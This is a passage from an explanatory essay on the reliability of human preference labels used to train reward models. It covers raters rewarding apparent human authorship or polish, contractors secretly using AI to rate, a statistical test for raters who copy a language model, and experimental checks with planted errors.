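Some preference data include answers written by people, and raters who recognise these as human may give them a bonus. With a bonus of 0.5 units, a recognised human answer would win 62 per cent of its comparisons with equally good machine answers. The reward model would then learn to favour signs of human authorship, such as a mention of the writer's grandmother, whether or not they help the user.

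Authorship also matters when a developer pays for human work and receives AI output instead. *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, September 2026) reported that contractors hired to improve OpenAI's models had lost their jobs for handing the work to AI. One contractor showed Cox what looked like a termination letter. An internal document tells reviewers not to use detection software, because it is unreliable, and to judge the overall pattern of a contractor's work instead.

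*Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers, of whom 100 had collected written answers from crowd workers. Forty-four of those 100 had seen answers that they attributed to a language model. This counts researchers, not answers, and some of the others may have received such answers without noticing. The paper also cites an earlier estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of crowd workers used language models for writing tasks. None of these figures measures how often raters copy a machine's choice between two answers.

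A machine's ability to pass as human directly damages preference data, because reviewers can't remove machine text that they don't recognise. *«Αιμομιξία» στην Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* ("Inbreeding" in artificial intelligence), a HuffPost Greece summary of interviews in *New Scientist*, quotes a worker who said that only the most careless get caught. Anyone who knows the usual signs of AI writing can tell the chatbot to avoid them.

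A click leaves no prose to inspect. Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, propose a statistical check that compares raters with a language model and with one another:

1. The developer has a language model label the same pairs, and groups together the pairs on which it gave the same label, say "left".
2. Within that group, she measures how often a rater agrees with a colleague about the same pair, and how often the rater's choice on one pair matches the colleague's choice on a different pair.
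3. She subtracts the second figure from the first. An honest rater should score above zero, because she and her colleague both respond to something in the pair that the model's label doesn't capture.

A rater who copies the model clicks "left" on every pair in the group. If her colleague clicks "left" on 70 per cent of them, she agrees with him 70 per cent of the time in both comparisons, and her score is zero. A rater who clicks at random also scores zero. The score would therefore help identify raters like another of Cox's contractors, who has worked for several AI companies and admitted to choosing at random or deliberately picking the worst answer.

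Zhang and colleagues tested the method on two sets of human labels with simulated cheaters. The method works only if the developer's model gives answers similar to those of the model the cheaters use, and it can miss a rater who reads the pairs and mixes her own judgement with the model's. It also can't reveal a hidden difference, because honest raters who are all misled by the same polish agree with one another and score well.

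A label copied from a model may be better than a hurried rater's own if the model catches an error she would have missed. But a hundred raters who copy the same model provide only one independent judgment. If that model favours polished answers over correct ones, the raters' agreement will look like strong evidence for the wrong answer.

### Does recognising a machine predict good ranking?

To justify using an authorship test to select good raters, someone would have to give the same people both the test and a rating task, then compare their scores. An 80 per cent chance of detecting a correlation of 0.3 would require about 85 raters, or more if each person's scores were noisy.

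Kabir and colleagues' twelve programmers come closest, because they tried both to recognise ChatGPT's answers and to find the errors in them. They usually recognised the answers but often missed the errors. The published averages don't show whether the programmers who were best at one task were also best at the other. The experts in Russell and colleagues' study were even better at recognising machine-written articles, and they seemed to rely little on factual accuracy.

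There is some evidence that people who are better at detecting machine text are also better at judging quality. The most accurate detector among Wang and colleagues' three readers of Russian news was also the only one who preferred human writing, although nobody checked which articles were better. Karpinska and colleagues found crowd workers who spent only seconds on their ratings, and such people would presumably do badly at both tasks. A crowd that mixes careful and hurried readers would therefore probably show a positive correlation between the two skills. There is less reason to expect one among careful readers, since a person can learn that chatbots overuse "testament" without getting better at checking quantities.

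A poor authorship score is therefore a sign that raters may be reading shallowly, and Wu's study found more direct evidence. On a fifth of the trials, participants chose an answer and then saw the other answer on the next page, under a heading that said they had picked it. They were asked to explain the choice. In 91 per cent of 200 such swaps, they raised no objection. One participant praised a muddled answer as "specific and accurate" after choosing a different one.

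This doesn't mean that 91 per cent of labels are wrong, because ordinary rating jobs record the original click and don't swap the answers. Some participants may have noticed the swaps and kept quiet, since 40 per cent showed some awareness of them. But many evidently remembered little of the text they had just judged.

### How to find out which case holds

Ordinary attention checks are not enough to rule out a hidden difference. Hosking and colleagues included answers to the wrong prompt as a check. Crowd workers scored these answers lower more than 97 per cent of the time, but still missed factual errors. To judge how reliable her labels are, a developer needs three further kinds of evidence and a follow-up question.

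1. **Plant errors.** Start with an answer that careful raters have checked, and make a copy with one realistic mistake. Write a plain and a polished version of each, and mix pairs of them into the normal work. Plain against polished, both correct, measures the pull of polish. Correct against wrong, in the same style, measures the effect of the error. Plain and correct against polished and wrong shows whether polish can hide the error. About 300 independent labels are enough to tell a 42 per cent share from an even split, with the usual 80 per cent power.
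2. **Repeat labels on real pairs.** Draw the pairs at random and have several raters judge each one alone, with the answers in a fresh order. It would take about 780 labels to tell 55 per cent from 50 on a single pair, so the developer should pool pairs of the same kind, such as recipes with quantities or answers with citations.
3. **Ask careful raters.** Two of them should judge the same pairs independently, with sources and enough time, and without seeing the votes. They should also judge pairs on which ordinary raters agreed, because a strong surface cue can produce strong agreement on the wrong answer. Huang and colleagues' specialists needed several rounds with fresh evidence before their verdicts became reliable, so a quick expert opinion won't do.
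4. **Reveal the error and ask again.** If ordinary raters switch to the correct answer, they had missed the mistake. If they stay with the polished one, they saw less harm in the mistake than the developer does, and she should reconsider either her instructions or her idea of quality.

The results point to different remedies:

| Ordinary raters | Careful raters | Likely case | What to change |
|---|---|---|---|
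| Split evenly | Call it a tie | True tie | Stop buying labels for such pairs, add a "no difference" option, or generate answers that differ more |
| Lean towards the better answer | Pick a winner | Faint difference | Buy more labels, or find more attentive raters |
| Lean towards the worse answer | Pick a winner | Hidden difference | Stop buying these labels, and help raters find the error or remove the cue |
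| Split evenly | Pick a winner | Raters miss the difference, or polish cancels out the error | Check the planted pairs to see which |

The last row is easy to mistake for a true tie. In the rice example, an error recall of 28 per cent gives an even split, although one recipe is plainly wrong. Only the careful raters' verdict distinguishes this split from a true tie.

To fix a hidden difference, a developer can raise error recall by giving raters the sources or more time, or by requiring them to mark errors before they choose. She can also send these pairs to careful raters. If careful raters find 90 per cent of the errors and ordinary raters find 10 per cent, careful raters must supply at least 22 per cent of the labels for the correct recipe to get a majority. Using only the careful raters' labels for these pairs would be safer.

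Removing the surface cue also works. If an editor puts both recipes into the same style, the correct one gets 54 per cent of the labels even when only one rater in ten notices the error. The difference in correctness, which style had hidden, now shows faintly in the labels, so collecting more of them will help. The editor has to preserve the facts and any honest expression of doubt, because a cautious tone may accurately reflect how reliable an answer is.

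After retraining the reward model, the developer should test it on planted pairs it hasn't seen. Accuracy on ordinary labels would be misleading, because a reward model that scores polished mistakes higher matches the labels most raters gave. If it still scores a friendly recipe with the wrong 250 g above a flat sentence with the correct 300 g, the new labels haven't fixed the problem.
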